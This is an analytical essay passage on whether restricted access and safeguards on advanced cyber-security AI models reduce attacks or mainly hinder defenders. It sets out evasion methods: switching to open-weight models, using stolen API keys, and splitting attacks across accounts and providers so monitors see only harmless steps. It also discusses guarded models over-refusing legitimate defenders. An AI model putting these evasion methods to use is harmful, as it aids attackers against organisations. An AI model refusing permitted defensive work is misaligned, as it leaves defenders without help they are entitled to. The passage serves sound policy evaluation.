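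Small organisations may lack the staff to use a powerful security model even if they qualify for access. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, to be used over about six months. Priority goes to water companies, electricity operators, local governments and small banks in the United States. About 2,000 organisations and workspaces then had approval to use Daybreak. Anthropic had estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools, so even a fast-growing programme reaches only a small share of them.

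### What attackers can use instead

An attacker whose requests are refused by a guarded model can switch to an open-weight one. Open-weight models may be weaker than the best guarded models, and how much protection the safeguards offer depends largely on how much weaker they are.

In June, Anthropic predicted that within six to twelve months many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos, and that they might release them without protection against misuse. Anthropic's lead would then end between December 2026 and June 2027, about 8 to 14 months after Mythos Preview reached its first partners. This forecast comes from a company that sells a model with such protection, and it covers rivals' models in general, whether or not they can be downloaded.

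The gap between open-weight models and the very best model may also be a poor measure of the risk. Every cyberattack in Anthropic's September 2026 report used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, which are less capable than Mythos, and some of the attacks succeeded against dozens of organisations. An open-weight model as good as those three would be enough for many attackers, even if it were far behind Mythos. However, the attackers in the report could already have used open-weight models and still chose Claude, which suggests that they considered it better or easier to use. Anthropic's records include only attackers who made that choice, so they don't show how many others used open-weight models instead.

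Public attack frameworks such as PentAGI make switching easier because they include the scaffolding and an attacker only has to supply a model. If the attacker uses a commercial provider's model, that provider's safeguards still apply.

Stolen API keys let an attacker use a model under somebody else's name. One criminal described by Anthropic downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search them for credentials like these. The model's safeguards still screen the attacker's requests, but the victim pays the bill and may lose the account. Keys stolen from a verified security team are more dangerous because they come with fewer safeguards. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic's Defense tier will no longer accept long-lived keys, and OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on an approved list. Both restrictions create extra administration for the security teams.

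Attackers can also divide the work among several providers and send a guarded model only difficult steps that look harmless. Getting the guarded model to refuse harmful requests more often does little against this, and refusing the harmless-looking steps too would mainly hurt honest customers.

### No attacks found on Fable or Mythos

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most heavily safeguarded models. The safeguards may have stopped attackers or driven them to other models. If so, Anthropic should have a record of blocked requests from accounts that tried to use Fable for an attack. A count of those accounts would be much stronger evidence that the safeguards work than the absence of successful attacks.

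Limited access could explain much of the result for Mythos, because Anthropic had offered it mainly to selected organisations. It is a weaker explanation for Fable, which was on general sale for about the last three months of the period. However, the US government at one point ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models.

The number of attackers who tried Fable matters, as a rough calculation shows. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts banned over one year, or about 208 per quarter. If 1% of a similar group had used Fable, and Anthropic had detected them at the same rate, it would have expected to find about two, and would have found none by chance about one time in eight. If 5% had used Fable, it would have expected to find about ten, and finding none by chance would be almost impossible.

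Anthropic may also have missed attacks. The people most able to get past Fable's safeguards are probably also good at hiding, and the experiments on decomposition attacks show that a monitor may detect little when work is spread over many accounts. An attack that began on Fable could also have been recorded as misuse of Opus 4.8, which answers the requests that Fable's classifiers block.

Anthropic found one case of somebody illicitly training a model on the outputs of its Fable or Mythos-class models, a practice known as distillation. At least one malicious user had therefore reached these models, which makes it less likely that limited access was the only barrier. However, distillation looks very different from hacking and may be easier to detect.

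The most cautious reading is that the safeguards made Fable unattractive to attackers while easier models were available. That is useful to Anthropic, but it prevented harm only if the attackers did worse with the models they used instead.

### Buying time or disarming defenders

Supporters of restricted access argue that it gives defenders a head start. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. By then, more than 33,000 had been rated high or critical in severity. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April, criminals could have been looking for the same flaws at the same time.

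Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it and the affected organisations install the update. Suppose that happens for 2,000 of those 33,000 serious flaws each month. A lead of 8 to 14 months would then be long enough to close 16,000 to 28,000 of them, leaving 5,000 to 17,000 open when rivals catch up. At 500 a month, most would still be open even after 14 months. Anthropic (2026) said in October that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and it has identified checking, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck.

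An update can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was, as in the automated attacks that Google reported in November. When flaws are found faster, some of the burden therefore falls on organisations that are slow to update, which may be the ones with the fewest staff.

Critics of restriction reply that attackers choose their tools freely while defenders follow the rules. *Defensive Refusal Bias* argues that a criminal with an unguarded model never has to explain a request, but a guarded model may refuse a defender when help matters most. If Anthropic's forecast is right, the imbalance will grow in 2027, because attackers would have models like Mythos while defenders without verified access would still have the blocked version.

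This objection is strongest against broad blocking that continues after equivalent models are freely available, and weaker against a short delay, because defenders lose little by waiting if attackers have to wait too. Both arguments therefore support quickly giving access to people who protect important systems, and loosening a safeguard once it no longer keeps anything from attackers, though they differ on how soon that happens.

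### What data would decide between them

The most useful measurement would be the delay between the release of a guarded model and the release of an open-weight model that can complete the same attacks. Researchers should test both with good scaffolding, because testing in a standard chat interface would make an open-weight model look safer than it is in a criminal's framework. They should also compare the open-weight model with older models that attackers have already used successfully.

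AI developers could publish how many accounts they blocked from their strongest models, and whether the users gave up, rephrased their requests or moved to a weaker model. They can't see what users do after switching to a competitor's model or an open-weight one. Investigators could fill part of that gap by taking a random sample of break-ins and recording any traces of the models the attackers used.

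A count of the fixes defenders have installed would be more useful than another count of discovered flaws, especially if it separated large companies from small ones. Developers could also publish how many applications for verified access they reject, how long they take to approve the rest and how often approved users still get refused.

The waiting list for Red Team access offers a fairer test. If Anthropic has more qualified applicants than it can admit at once, it could admit them in random order and, after a few months, compare the organisations with access to those still waiting. If those with access had fewer serious unpatched flaws and fewer break-ins, the difference would show how much the restriction harms defenders. Comparing that harm with how long the restriction delays attackers would show whether the restriction is worthwhile.
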